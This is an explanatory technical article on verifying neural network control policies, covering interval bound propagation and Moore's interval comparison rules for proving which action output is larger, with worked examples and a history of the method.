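# Interval propagation and Moore's comparison rules for verifying which output of a neural network policy is larger

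## What is an output-ordering property of a policy?

Interval propagation and Moore's comparison rules are two steps of a method for checking how a neural network policy will behave before it controls a machine. A policy maps an observed state, such as a robot's distance readings, to an action, such as a left turn. Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's outputs over a whole region of states. Moore's rules, which come from the mathematician Ramon Moore's work on interval arithmetic in the 1960s, then compare those limits to determine which output is larger. Researchers use the method to check safety rules such as "with an obstacle close on the right, never turn right". Such a rule can be stated as a comparison of outputs because the policy chooses its action by comparing them.

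### From layers to actions

A feed-forward network consists of layers, and each layer takes in the numbers that the previous one produced. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i),

where z_0 is the input to the network. In words, every neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function σ. Training sets the weights and biases, and afterwards they stay fixed. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The output layer often has no activation function at all.

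The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y0 = h1 − h2, y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.6

At the state (0.8, 0.3), the hidden values are h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0.5, so y0 = 0.6 and y1 = 2.2. At (0.3, 0.8), the second neuron's sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the outputs are y0 = 1.1 and y1 = 1.7.

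If this network is a policy, y0 and y1 belong to two actions, and the policy takes the action with the higher output. There are two usual readings of the outputs. In a deep Q-network, as Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, explain, each output estimates an action value: the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. A greedy policy picks the highest estimate. In the other reading the outputs describe a probability distribution over the actions, and the agent takes the most probable one, which is how Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, define following a policy. (Some policies draw the action at random from the distribution instead, and an ordering tells us less about those.)

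The probabilities usually come from a softmax function, for which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the formula

p_i = exp(y_i) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_n)).

The softmax uses the same denominator for every action, and the exponential function is increasing, so the action with the highest score y_i also has the highest probability. For example, scores of 0.6 and 2.2 become probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.83. A verifier can therefore compare the raw scores and ignore the softmax, whose exponentials would complicate the calculation.

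The value of one output does not determine which action the policy chooses unless the other outputs are also known. Adding 100 to both outputs of the small network does not change which action it picks in any state. Even the softmax probabilities stay the same, because a factor of exp(100) cancels. At the corner (0, 0) of the input region, the outputs are y0 = 0 and y1 = 0.6, so the network picks action 1 with a score of 0.6. At the corner (1, 1), they are y0 = 2 and y1 = 2.6, so the network does not pick action 0, even though its score of 2 is higher than the 0.6 that was enough for action 1 at (0, 0).

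### Two forms of property

A safety property of a network has a condition on the inputs and a demand on the outputs. The condition is usually a box, meaning a region that gives each input its own lower and upper limit. In the form that many interval-based tools handle, the demand concerns a single output:

if x0 ∈ [a0, b0] and … and xn ∈ [an, bn], then yj ∈ [c, d].

This suits a network whose output is itself a physical quantity. If yj is the speed of a motor, an upper limit on yj is exactly what an engineer wants to know. It suits action scores badly, for the reason just given, and Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, replaced the demand with a comparison:

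if x0 ∈ [a0, b0] and … and xn ∈ [an, bn], then yj > yi.

This second form is an output-ordering property, the claim that one output is larger than another for every input in the box. For the small network above, the property to check is that y1 is larger than y0 for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The inequality is strict because if the two outputs were equal, the action would depend on the programmer's rule for breaking ties.

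A year later Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an example for a robot that has to avoid obstacles. The policy has four inputs, x0 to x3, which are the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for a metre or more. The input x0 is the distance on the right and x1 the distance on the left. There are two outputs, y0 for turning right and y1 for turning left. The rule in English is that the robot must turn left when an obstacle is close on the right and the other directions are free. To make "close" precise, the authors suppose that someone has measured the smallest distance at which the robot, moving at top speed, can still avoid a collision by turning the other way, and that this distance is 0.07 metres. The property is then

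if x0 ∈ [0, 0.07] and x1, x2, x3 ∈ (0.07, 1], then y0 < y1.

The box takes up 0.07 × 0.93³, or about 5.6%, of the volume of all possible inputs, and the ordering has to hold at every point in it. It includes states that the English sentence would hardly cover. The formula defines "free" as "farther away than 0.07", so a robot with one obstacle 7 centimetres to its right and another 8 centimetres to its left still has to turn left. A proof of the property would prove the formula for these states too, so whoever writes the box has to decide whether the requirement is acceptable there.

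### "Always" and "never"

"Always turn left" and "never turn right" are the same claim when a policy has only those two actions. If it has three or more, it can avoid turning right without turning left, and this difference affects how hard the claim is to prove.

The property "always choose action j" requires yj to be larger than every other output at every input in the box. With n actions, this means n − 1 orderings must hold.

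"Never choose action a" requires much less. At each input, at least one other output must beat ya, and it need not be the same one each time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the case of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and the actions forward (y0), left (y1) and right (y2). The rule that it must never drive forward becomes

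max(y1, y2) > y0.

Suppose the scores for forward, left and right are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.2 in one state, and 1.0, 0.3 and 1.2 in another. The robot goes left in the first state and right in the second, so it avoids driving forward in both, even though neither left nor right outscores forward in both. A verifier can prove a "never" property by showing that one particular action always outscores the forbidden one, but if it checks only for this, it can fail to prove properties that are true.

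Notation can obscure whether an output must be lower than all the others or only at least one of them. Corsi and colleagues tested a robotic arm with twelve outputs, and one of their properties forbids the arm to rotate its first joint to the left when that joint is already at its left limit. They explain that y0, the output for this rotation, need only be lower than at least one of the others. But the formula beside that explanation in their 2020 paper puts y0 below a bracketed list of the eleven other outputs, which a reader could take to mean below all of them.

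Rules that forbid an action come up wherever a machine moves near something it could hit. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) has a rule that a boat must never choose to move left in a certain region near the coastline. A rule can also forbid several actions at once. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a property can require the most probable action to be outside a prohibited set whenever the safety sensor readings are in a given region.

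### How new was the ordering form?

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, at the University of Verona, started from interval-based verifiers such as Neurify, which compute limits for a network's outputs. They observed that limits for one output at a time do not show which action a policy will take. In their 2020 paper they stated the ordering form and proposed to check it with Moore's rule for comparing intervals. In their 2021 paper they built a tool around it, ProVe, for what they called behavioral properties, broad rules of sensible conduct that someone can write down without deep knowledge of the environment. Their 2020 robot-navigation rules were of the "always" kind (with obstacles close on the left and in front, turn right), while two of the three in 2021 were of the "never" kind.

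Mazouni and colleagues, summarising this work, write that the usual definition of safety properties does not allow the verification of network policies, but this is true only of the narrow form with one output and one interval. The general form in Liu and colleagues requires only that the outputs lie in some set 𝒴 whenever the inputs lie in a set 𝒳, and their own example of 𝒴 is an ordering. They want an image classifier to keep its label i* when the image changes slightly, so they require y_i* > y_j for every other j, which is the "always" form.

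Researchers had also verified orderings on a real policy before 2020. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, so the inequalities are reversed. The first property sets a fixed limit (the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1500), and the other nine compare outputs. One requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and another requires that neither strong turn ever has the lowest score when the vertical separation is large.

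The Verona group's specific contribution is a way to verify orderings with interval propagation, which takes little compute and is easy to run in parallel but produces a separate interval for each output. They concede that existing tools could handle simple cases of decision-making if someone first modified the network by hand. Ordering properties have since become common. According to Marzari and colleagues, the specification language VNN-LIB can express rankings of actions as linear constraints on the outputs, so off-the-shelf verifiers accept them.

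### Why testing is not enough

Testing many inputs and comparing the outputs can refute an ordering property by finding one input that violates it, but cannot prove the property, because the box contains infinitely many points and testing covers only finitely many.

One might hope that a network does nothing surprising between two nearby test points. ReLU networks offer no such assurance, and it takes only three extra neurons to see why. Add the following term to y0 in the small network:

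2000·ReLU(x1 − 0.500) − 4000·ReLU(x1 − 0.501) + 2000·ReLU(x1 − 0.502)

The term is zero up to x1 = 0.500, rises to 2 at x1 = 0.501, and returns to zero from x1 = 0.502 onwards. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01 in both inputs, none of the 10,201 points falls inside this spike, so the altered network gives the same outputs as the original at all of them. But at (0.501, 1) the original outputs are y0 = 1.501 and y1 = 2.101, and the spike raises y0 to 3.501, so the ordering fails. Random tests do somewhat better than the grid, but the spike covers only 0.2% of the box, so there is about a 13% chance that a thousand random inputs all miss it.

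Katz and colleagues had the same worry about real networks. Their plot of the advice ACAS Xu gives in a head-on encounter showed tidy regions for each piece of advice. But they pointed out that the plot came from a finite set of samples and that the system might give wrong advice at other inputs, so they wanted proofs.

### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. It is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it eventually proves or disproves every property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. Completeness is harder to achieve. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method can decide all of them in a time that stays manageable as the networks grow. Many verifiers therefore leave some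 properties undecided so that they can run faster.

The Verona group's first method was not sound. To estimate the limits of an output on a region, Corsi and colleagues sampled points from the region (20 in one comparison) and took the smallest and largest output values. In that comparison, the method gave a range 0.0063 wide, while the true width, estimated from ten million samples, was 0.0091. Limits that are too narrow can appear to prove an ordering that fails at an unsampled point. Corsi and colleagues knew this and called the method semi-formal. Interval propagation instead gives limits that contain every value the output can take, and usually some that it cannot.

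For a given box, a verifier that works with such limits can reach three verdicts:

- proved: the ordering holds at every point of the box;
- violated: the ordering fails at every point of the box;
- undecided: the limits establish neither.

The second verdict is stronger than the ordinary sense of "violated", in which one counterexample is enough. Liu and colleagues use the word in the ordinary sense. Marzari and colleagues define it once as the existence of a single bad input and once as the case where everything the network can output over the region is unsafe. The terms "SAT" and "UNSAT", which many tools print, are also ambiguous. In *Reluplex* "UNSAT" means that the search found no violating input, so the property holds, while in the 2021 paper from Verona "SAT" means that the property holds.

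The network with the spike shows why the stronger sense needs a third verdict. Its ordering property is false because the ordering fails near x1 = 0.501. But the ordering holds on more than 99% of the box, so "violated" in the sense of the list above would also be wrong. The only correct verdict for the whole box is "undecided", however precise the limits are. A verifier can do better only by splitting the box into smaller ones and judging each separately.

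## How does interval propagation bound a network's outputs?

To reach any of the three verdicts, a verifier needs bounds that contain every value an output takes on the box. Interval propagation computes them by running the network once with intervals in place of numbers. The input x1 is the whole interval [0, 1] instead of a single value such as 0.8. Each neuron also receives an interval, and the last layer gives a lower and an upper bound for each output. The method needs only a few rules of arithmetic and one theorem, all of which go back to Moore.

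### Arithmetic with intervals

The notation [a, b] stands for all real numbers from a to b, including both ends. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives the operations on intervals from elementary facts about inequalities. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y is at least a + c and at most b + d. Multiplying an inequality by −1 reverses it, so −x lies between −b and −a. Subtracting y is the same as adding −y. The rules that a network needs are therefore

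[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

w · [a, b] = [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, and [wb, wa] if w < 0.

When one interval is subtracted from another, the smallest value of x − y comes from the smallest x and the largest y, so [0, 1] − [0, 1] is [−1, 1], not zero. Multiplying an interval by a negative number swaps its ends, so −2 times [1, 3] is [−6, −2].

Moore also gives a rule for multiplying two intervals, which takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints as the bounds of the result. This rule is not needed for a trained network, because its weights are fixed and every product multiplies an interval by a number.

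### The inclusion theorem

Each of these rules returns exactly the set of possible results, provided that x and y vary independently. A network chains thousands of such operations. The inclusion theorem guarantees that if you replace every number in a calculation with an interval that contains it, and every operation with its interval version, the final interval contains the true result.

de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, quote Moore's theorem for rational expressions, which use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. ReLU and tanh are not rational, so a proof for networks has to allow other functions as well. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, do this with the concept of an inclusion function. For a function e, an inclusion function E takes a box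 Z and returns a box E(Z) that contains e(z) for every z in Z.

Now write the network as a chain of steps, f(x) = e_L(… e_2(e_1(x))), where each step is either a weighted sum or an activation, and suppose that every step e_k has an inclusion function E_k. Start with the input box Z_0 = X and compute Z_k = E_k(Z_(k−1)) for each step in turn. The claim is that Z_L contains f(x) for every x in X. The proof is a short induction:

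1. Take any x in X and follow it through the network, so that z_0 = x and z_k = e_k(z_(k−1)). At the start, z_0 lies in Z_0.
2. Suppose z_(k−1) lies in Z_(k−1). Because E_k is an inclusion function for e_k, the value z_k = e_k(z_(k−1)) lies in E_k(Z_(k−1)), which is Z_k.
3. So z_k lies in Z_k at every step, including the last, and z_L is f(x). Since x was an arbitrary point of X, Z_L contains every output that the network produces on X.

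The intermediate box Z_(k−1) may contain points that no input produces. These points make the later boxes wider than necessary, but those boxes still contain the network's actual values, because the proof only requires the actual z_(k−1) to be somewhere in Z_(k−1). Interval propagation is therefore sound, and a programmer can check soundness one type of layer at a time.

The theorem does not limit the width of the interval, so an inclusion function that always returns [−∞, ∞] would satisfy it. Harapanahalli and colleagues call an inclusion function tight if it returns the smallest possible interval, and they note that composing tight inclusion functions does not always produce a tight one.

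Verifiers also use a second property. In the version of the theorem that de Weerdt and colleagues quote, if every input interval shrinks, the resulting interval stays inside the earlier one. Shrinking the inputs to single points gives the containment of true values again. The bounds on part of a box are therefore never worse than the bounds on the whole box, so splitting a box does not loosen them.

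### The affine step

A layer first computes weighted sums and then applies its activation function. For the sums, take a neuron with bias b and weights w_j on the incoming values h_j, where each h_j lies in [l_j, u_j]. To make the sum as small as possible, every term should be as small as possible. A term with a positive weight is smallest when h_j is at its lower bound, and a term with a negative weight is smallest when h_j is at its upper bound. The new lower bound is therefore

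l' = b + (sum of w_j · l_j over the positive weights) + (sum of w_j · u_j over the negative weights),

and the new upper bound u' is the same expression with l_j and u_j exchanged. Corsi and colleagues write this for a whole layer by splitting the weight matrix W into two parts. W⁺ keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ keeps the negative ones. Then

l' = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u' = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

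Each neuron's new bounds are exact for the box it receives. The neuron reaches l' when each h_j equals the endpoint that the formula uses, and the box contains every combination of endpoints. The network's bounds become loose only because the box lets all the hidden values vary independently, which they cannot do in a real network.

There is an equivalent form that needs fewer multiplications. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. In these terms the affine step is

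μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

To derive this, substitute l = μ − r and u = μ + r into the formula for l':

l' = W⁺(μ − r) + W⁻(μ + r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)μ + b − (W⁺ − W⁻)r.

The sum W⁺ + W⁻ is W, and the difference W⁺ − W⁻ is |W| because subtracting the negative entries makes them positive. So l' = (Wμ + b) − |W|r, and the same substitution gives u' = (Wμ + b) + |W|r.

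In this form, the centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The layer multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights, so the radii can only add up, and a weight of −3 widens the result as much as a weight of 3. The bias shifts the interval without changing its width.

### The activation step

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function never decrease: a larger input never gives a smaller output. If z lies between l and u, then σ(z) lies between σ(l) and σ(u), and applying the function to the two ends gives the new interval

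[σ(l), σ(u)].

For a continuous function this is again the exact range. ReLU leaves [0, 2] unchanged, maps [−3, −1] to the single point 0, and maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Tanh maps [−1, 1] to about [−0.76, 0.76].

An activation cannot be applied to the centre and radius separately. For example, ReLU maps the interval [−1, 1], with centre 0 and radius 1, to [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, but applying ReLU to the centre and radius would leave them at 0 and 1. A program therefore converts to lower and upper bounds before each activation and back to centre and radius afterwards. Gowal and colleagues consider this slight extra work worthwhile because the matrix products take up most of the time.

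The endpoint rule fails for activation functions that go down and then up, such as SiLU, z/(1 + exp(−z)). On the interval [−2, 0], SiLU is about −0.238 and 0 at the ends but falls to about −0.278 in between. The endpoint rule would miss the lowest values, so the verifier would no longer be sound. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, fixes this by also evaluating the function at its turning point whenever that point lies inside the interval. SiLU has its minimum at z = −1.2785, so the program needs to store only that number. Meyer also warns that several tools that claim to handle general activation functions work only for monotone ones, in their theory or in their code, so it is worth checking that a tool handles SiLU before trusting its proof about a SiLU policy.

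### The example network, step by step

For the example network, with x1 and x2 in [0, 1], the interval pass goes as follows:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| x1 − x2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| y0 = h1 − h2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.6 | 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6 |

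So y0 lies in [−1, 2] and y1 lies in [0.6, 3.6] for every state in the box.

The centre-and-radius form gives the same result. Both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first layer's sums have centres 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and each has radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, h1 has centre 1 and radius 1, and h2 has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output y0 has centre 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and y1 has centre 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 and radius 1.5.

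The outputs calculated earlier for the states (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) lie within these bounds. But y0 never comes near −1 on this box, because that would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 at the same input, and no input gives both.

Both the strength and the weakness of the method are more extreme in the altered network, the one with a narrow spike that a grid of test points missed. The spike adds three terms to y0. Over the box, the first, 2000·ReLU(x1 − 0.500), lies in [0, 1000]. The second, with its factor of −4000, lies in [−1996, 0], and the third lies in [0, 996]. The bounds for y0 become

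[−1 − 1996, 2 + 1000 + 996] = [−1997, 1998].

This interval contains the 3.501 that y0 reaches at the top of the spike, but it is more than a thousand times wider than y0's actual range on this box, which is 0 to 3.501.

### What it costs

A layer with n incoming values and m neurons has mn weights, and evaluating it at one state takes mn multiplications. The form with W⁺ and W⁻ needs four matrix products, or 4mn multiplications, and at least half of them are by zero because no weight is non-zero in both matrices. The centre-and-radius form needs two products, one with W and one with |W|. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate that bounding the outputs over a whole box of states takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary evaluations of the network at a single state).

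Interval propagation also needs little memory, because the program keeps two numbers for each neuron and can discard a layer's bounds once it has computed the next layer's. Tighter methods need more memory. Many of them use linear relaxation, which bounds a neuron above and below by linear functions of other neurons and so keeps some of the dependence between them. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example network of 20 neurons whose lower bounds alone form a 20 × 20 table of coefficients, most of them zero. Intervals for the same network take 40 numbers.

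Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest when they apply the same operation to a large block of numbers, and interval propagation consists almost entirely of such operations. Suppose a verifier has cut the input region into 1,000 sub-boxes. It can store their centres as the columns of one matrix and their radii as the columns of another. Multiplying the first by W and the second by |W| propagates all 1,000 sub-boxes through the layer at once. No sub-box depends on the result for another, and the computation doesn't branch. Corsi and colleagues designed ProVe to use this independence. When the sub-boxes do not all fit into the GPU's memory, ProVe loads them in portions. The loading takes time, and they say this is why ProVe is slightly slower on properties that are quick to verify.

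In 2021 they also argued that the tighter methods cannot easily run in parallel, which made plain intervals attractive despite their width. This argument is weaker today. Singh and colleagues trace much of the slowness to decisions about how to combine the bounds, which ordinary implementations make on the central processor between numerical steps. If a decision depends on a number the GPU has just computed, the GPU has to wait for it. Most of these decisions depend only on the network's architecture, so their tool, Scepter, makes them once in advance and generates a program that it can reuse for other weights and input boxes. With it they ran DeepPoly, a widely used linear-relaxation method, on an image network with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000. Interval propagation still needs less arithmetic for each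 box, but its suitability for GPUs now sets it apart less.

### From rounding errors to neural networks

Moore was working on a different problem, the rounding errors in computer arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, and discarding the rest can ruin the result of a long calculation without any warning. *A Bibliography of Publications of Ramon E. Moore* (Beebe, 2026) lists a 1959 report on automatic error analysis for the aerospace company Lockheed, the November 1962 Stanford dissertation *Interval Arithmetic and Automatic Error Analysis in Digital Computing*, and the 1966 book *Interval Analysis*.

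One of Moore's examples from 1968 shows how much intervals can widen. It starts from I_0 = 0.63212… and computes I_n = 1 − n·I_(n−1) for n = 1 to 7. The correct value of I_7 is about 0.112, but rounding the starting value to 0.63 and calculating exactly from there gives 10.8. With intervals, the calculation starts from [0.63, 0.64] and ends at [−39.6, 10.8]. This interval contains the correct value but is too wide to be a useful estimate, which shows that two digits were far too few. The calculation has the same form as a network with one neuron per layer, the weights −1, −2, …, −7 and no activation function. By the radius formula, the starting width of 0.01 grows by a factor of 1 × 2 × … × 7 = 5040, to 50.4, which is the width of Moore's result.

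The endpoints of an interval are also computed with rounded arithmetic, so Moore rounded them outwards to keep the guarantee. The proof of the inclusion theorem above assumes exact arithmetic, so a verifier running on a real machine has to handle rounding separately. One way is to define the intervals over the machine's floating-point numbers from the start, as *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) does.

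Interval methods came to neural networks from several fields. De Weerdt and colleagues, aerospace engineers in Delft, used them in reinforcement learning. Their network takes a state and an action as inputs and outputs the action's value, so a greedy policy has to search for the action with the largest output. They bounded the output over boxes of possible actions and discarded every box whose upper bound was below a value the network was certain to reach in another box. This compares intervals for one output on two boxes, whereas an output-ordering property compares two outputs on the same box.

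A year later, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) addressed safety directly in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the network with an abstract version made of linear arithmetic constraints and checked it with an automatic solver. If the abstract network is safe, so is the real one, the same one-way guarantee as in the inclusion theorem. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this work the seminal contribution to the field, but according to Corsi and colleagues, the approach had trouble scaling and could not handle general networks with a mixture of activation functions.

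Xiang and colleagues, in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017), also worked layer by layer, but used polyhedra (shapes with flat faces) instead of intervals. They computed the reachable set, which is every output that the inputs in a region can produce, as a union of polyhedra. Polyhedra can follow the real shape of that set, which a box cannot. But a ReLU can cut a polyhedron in two wherever its input changes sign, and Corsi and colleagues note that the number of pieces grows exponentially. Xiang and colleagues named using fewer polyhedra as the key step towards deeper networks. Interval propagation avoids this growth because it always keeps a single box per layer.

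The name "interval bound propagation" became established through research on certified training, which uses computed bounds during training to make the finished network easier to verify. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presented several ways of bounding neurons, some faster to compute and others more precise. Three months later, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the fastest kind was enough if one trained with it carefully. They credited the calculation to interval arithmetic and wrote that earlier papers, including the one by Mirman and colleagues, had already studied the core approach to some extent.

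Mirman and colleagues took their terms from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing computer programs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) traces the theory to a 1977 paper by Cousot and Cousot. In that literature, boxes are called the "interval domain", and the rule for computing a layer's output box from its input box is called an "abstract transformer". The calculation is the same as in the table above.

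## When do Moore's rules show that one output is larger?

Interval propagation produces a separate interval for each output. On the example network these are [−1, 2] for y0 and [0.6, 3.6] for y1. To say anything about the policy's choice, a verifier has to compare them. Corsi and colleagues use a rule from Moore's interval arithmetic: if y' lies in [a, b] and y'' lies in [c, d], then

b < c ⇒ y' < y''.

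y' is smaller than y'' if the upper bound of y' is below the lower bound of y''. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, applied the same test, which they called "Moore's comparison rules", to a policy for a surgical robot.

### The proof, and why the converse fails

Take any input x in the box. The computed intervals contain every value that the outputs take on the box, so

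y'(x) ≤ b < c ≤ y''(x).

Since x was arbitrary, y' is smaller than y'' at every input. The intervals need not be tight, but they must contain all the output values, so bounds estimated from sampled points are not enough.

The converse is false, because y' can be smaller than y'' at every input even when b is not less than c. For example, with a single input x in [0, 1] and outputs y' = x and y'' = x + 0.5, the second output is always larger by 0.5. The intervals are [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], so b = 1 is not less than c = 0.5. Both intervals are exact, so a better method of computing them would not help.

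The rule fails here because b < c is a stronger condition than the property requires. A policy only compares its outputs at the same state, but b < c implies that y' at any input in the box is smaller than y'' at any other input in the box. This is false in the example, where y' is 0.9 at x = 0.9 and y'' is only 0.6 at x = 0.1.

### An order with gaps

The rule defines an order on intervals, in which [a, b] < [c, d] means b < c. The order is transitive. If [a, b] < [c, d] and [c, d] < [e, f], then b < c ≤ d < e, so [a, b] < [e, f]. No interval is less than itself, because that would require b < a.

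Two overlapping intervals cannot be ranked. Zapata, Kreinovich and colleagues give the example of a value x in [0.9, 1.1] and a value y in [1.0, 1.2]. Either could be larger, since x could be 0.9 and y 1.2, or x could be 1.1 and y 1.0.

Two outputs that the rule leaves unranked need not be about equal. Suppose y0 lies in [0, 1], y1 in [0.5, 2.5] and y2 in [2, 3]. The interval for y1 overlaps the other two, so the rule can't rank y1 against either. But it ranks y0 below y2, which is enough to prove that the policy never chooses action 0.

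Writers disagree about what to call this order. Karmakar and Bhunia (2012), in *A Comparative Study of Different Order Relations of Intervals*, write that it is not a partial order, but give no reason. nLab's *interval arithmetic*, a page on a mathematics wiki, calls it a linear order, which would normally mean that any two different intervals can be ranked, but Moore's rule does not rank overlapping intervals. The disagreement about whether it is a partial order is only about definitions. Nehmeier and Wolff von Gudenberg (2010), in *Interval Comparisons and Lattice Operations based on the Interval Overlapping Relation*, require a partial order to be reflexive, meaning that every element is related to itself, as in 3 ≤ 3. Moore's "less than" is not reflexive, just as the ordinary < on numbers is not. It is a strict partial order, which is a transitive relation in which nothing is less than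 itself.

### Moore's other relation

According to Karmakar and Bhunia, Moore defined two transitive relations between intervals, "less than" and inclusion. An interval [a, b] is included in [c, d], written [a, b] ⊆ [c, d], if c ≤ a and b ≤ d. Moore also called two intervals equal if they have the same endpoints.

Inclusion is useful in propagation, where it means that the bounds on a sub-box lie within the bounds on the whole box, but it doesn't show which output is larger. If y' lies in [1, 2] and y'' in [0, 3], the first interval is inside the second, and either output could be larger. Equal intervals don't rank the outputs either. For x in [0, 1], the outputs y' = x and y'' = 1 − x both have the exact range [0, 1], but they are equal only at x = 0.5. For output-ordering properties, Moore's rules therefore reduce to testing whether the upper bound of one interval is below the lower bound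 of the other (b < c), in one direction or the other.

### Later ways of comparing intervals

Two intervals can lie in 13 positions relative to each other, and Nehmeier and Wolff von Gudenberg take names for them from earlier work on the logic of time. As one interval slides past another from left to right, it is first "before" the other, then "meets" it when the endpoints touch, then "overlaps" it, and so on until it is "after" it. Moore's rule covers exactly the "before" position. The other names separate cases that the rule does not distinguish, such as containment and a shared endpoint.

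Some programming languages offer two versions of "less than". [a, b] is *certainly* less than [c, d] if every value in the first interval is below every value in the second, which is Moore's condition b < c. It is *possibly* less if at least one value in the first is below at least one value in the second, which holds when a < d. In the example network, y0 is possibly less than y1 because −1 < 3.6, and y1 is also possibly less than y0 because 0.6 < 2. These comparisons use only the intervals, so there may be no state of the robot that produces the two values together.

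The choice of comparison version can introduce an error into a verifier. In the interval library of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, the default comparison returns true if the relation holds for all pairs of values, returns false if it holds for none, and otherwise throws an exception. A programmer can switch to a three-valued version that returns "indeterminate" instead of throwing the exception, or to the "certain" version, which returns false. In the "certain" version, false can therefore mean either that the ordering fails for every pair or that the bounds do not settle it. A verifier that counted every false as a violation would report violations that may not exist.

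Other schemes can also rank intervals that overlap. Karmakar and Bhunia compare eleven proposals, most of them meant for decisions under uncertainty. In one of their examples, the possible profits are A = [1, 6], B = [2, 3] and C = [4, 5]. Moore's rule ranks B below C but leaves A unranked, so an investor who has to pick one can't use it to choose between A and C. Hu and Wang's order compares the centres of the intervals and, if these are equal, prefers the narrower interval. It ranks C first, then A, then B. Ishibuchi and Tanaka's order ranks one interval below another if the two differ and neither endpoint of the first is higher than the corresponding endpoint of the second.

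Neither order can prove that one output of a policy is always larger than another. For x in [0, 1], let y' = 1 − x and y'' = x + 0.5. The intervals are [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], and both orders rank y' below y''. At x = 0, however, y' is 1 and y'' is 0.5. An investor may accept a rule that is usually right, but a safety proof must hold at every input, so a verifier must leave overlapping intervals like these unranked.

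### From the rule to a verdict

To check the property y'' > y' on a box, a verifier can proceed as follows:

1. Propagate the box through the network to get [a, b] for y' and [c, d] for y''.
2. If b < c, return "proved".
3. If d ≤ a, return "violated". In this case y''(x) ≤ d ≤ a ≤ y'(x) at every input x, so y'' is never the larger output.
4. Otherwise return "undecided".

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) list the same three results in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, a study of an autonomous boat, and divide the undecided regions further.

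On the example network, y' is y0 and y'' is y1. The upper bound of y0 is 2 and the lower bound of y1 is 0.6. Step 2 does not apply because 2 is not less than 0.6, and step 3 does not apply because 3.6 is greater than −1, so the verdict is "undecided".

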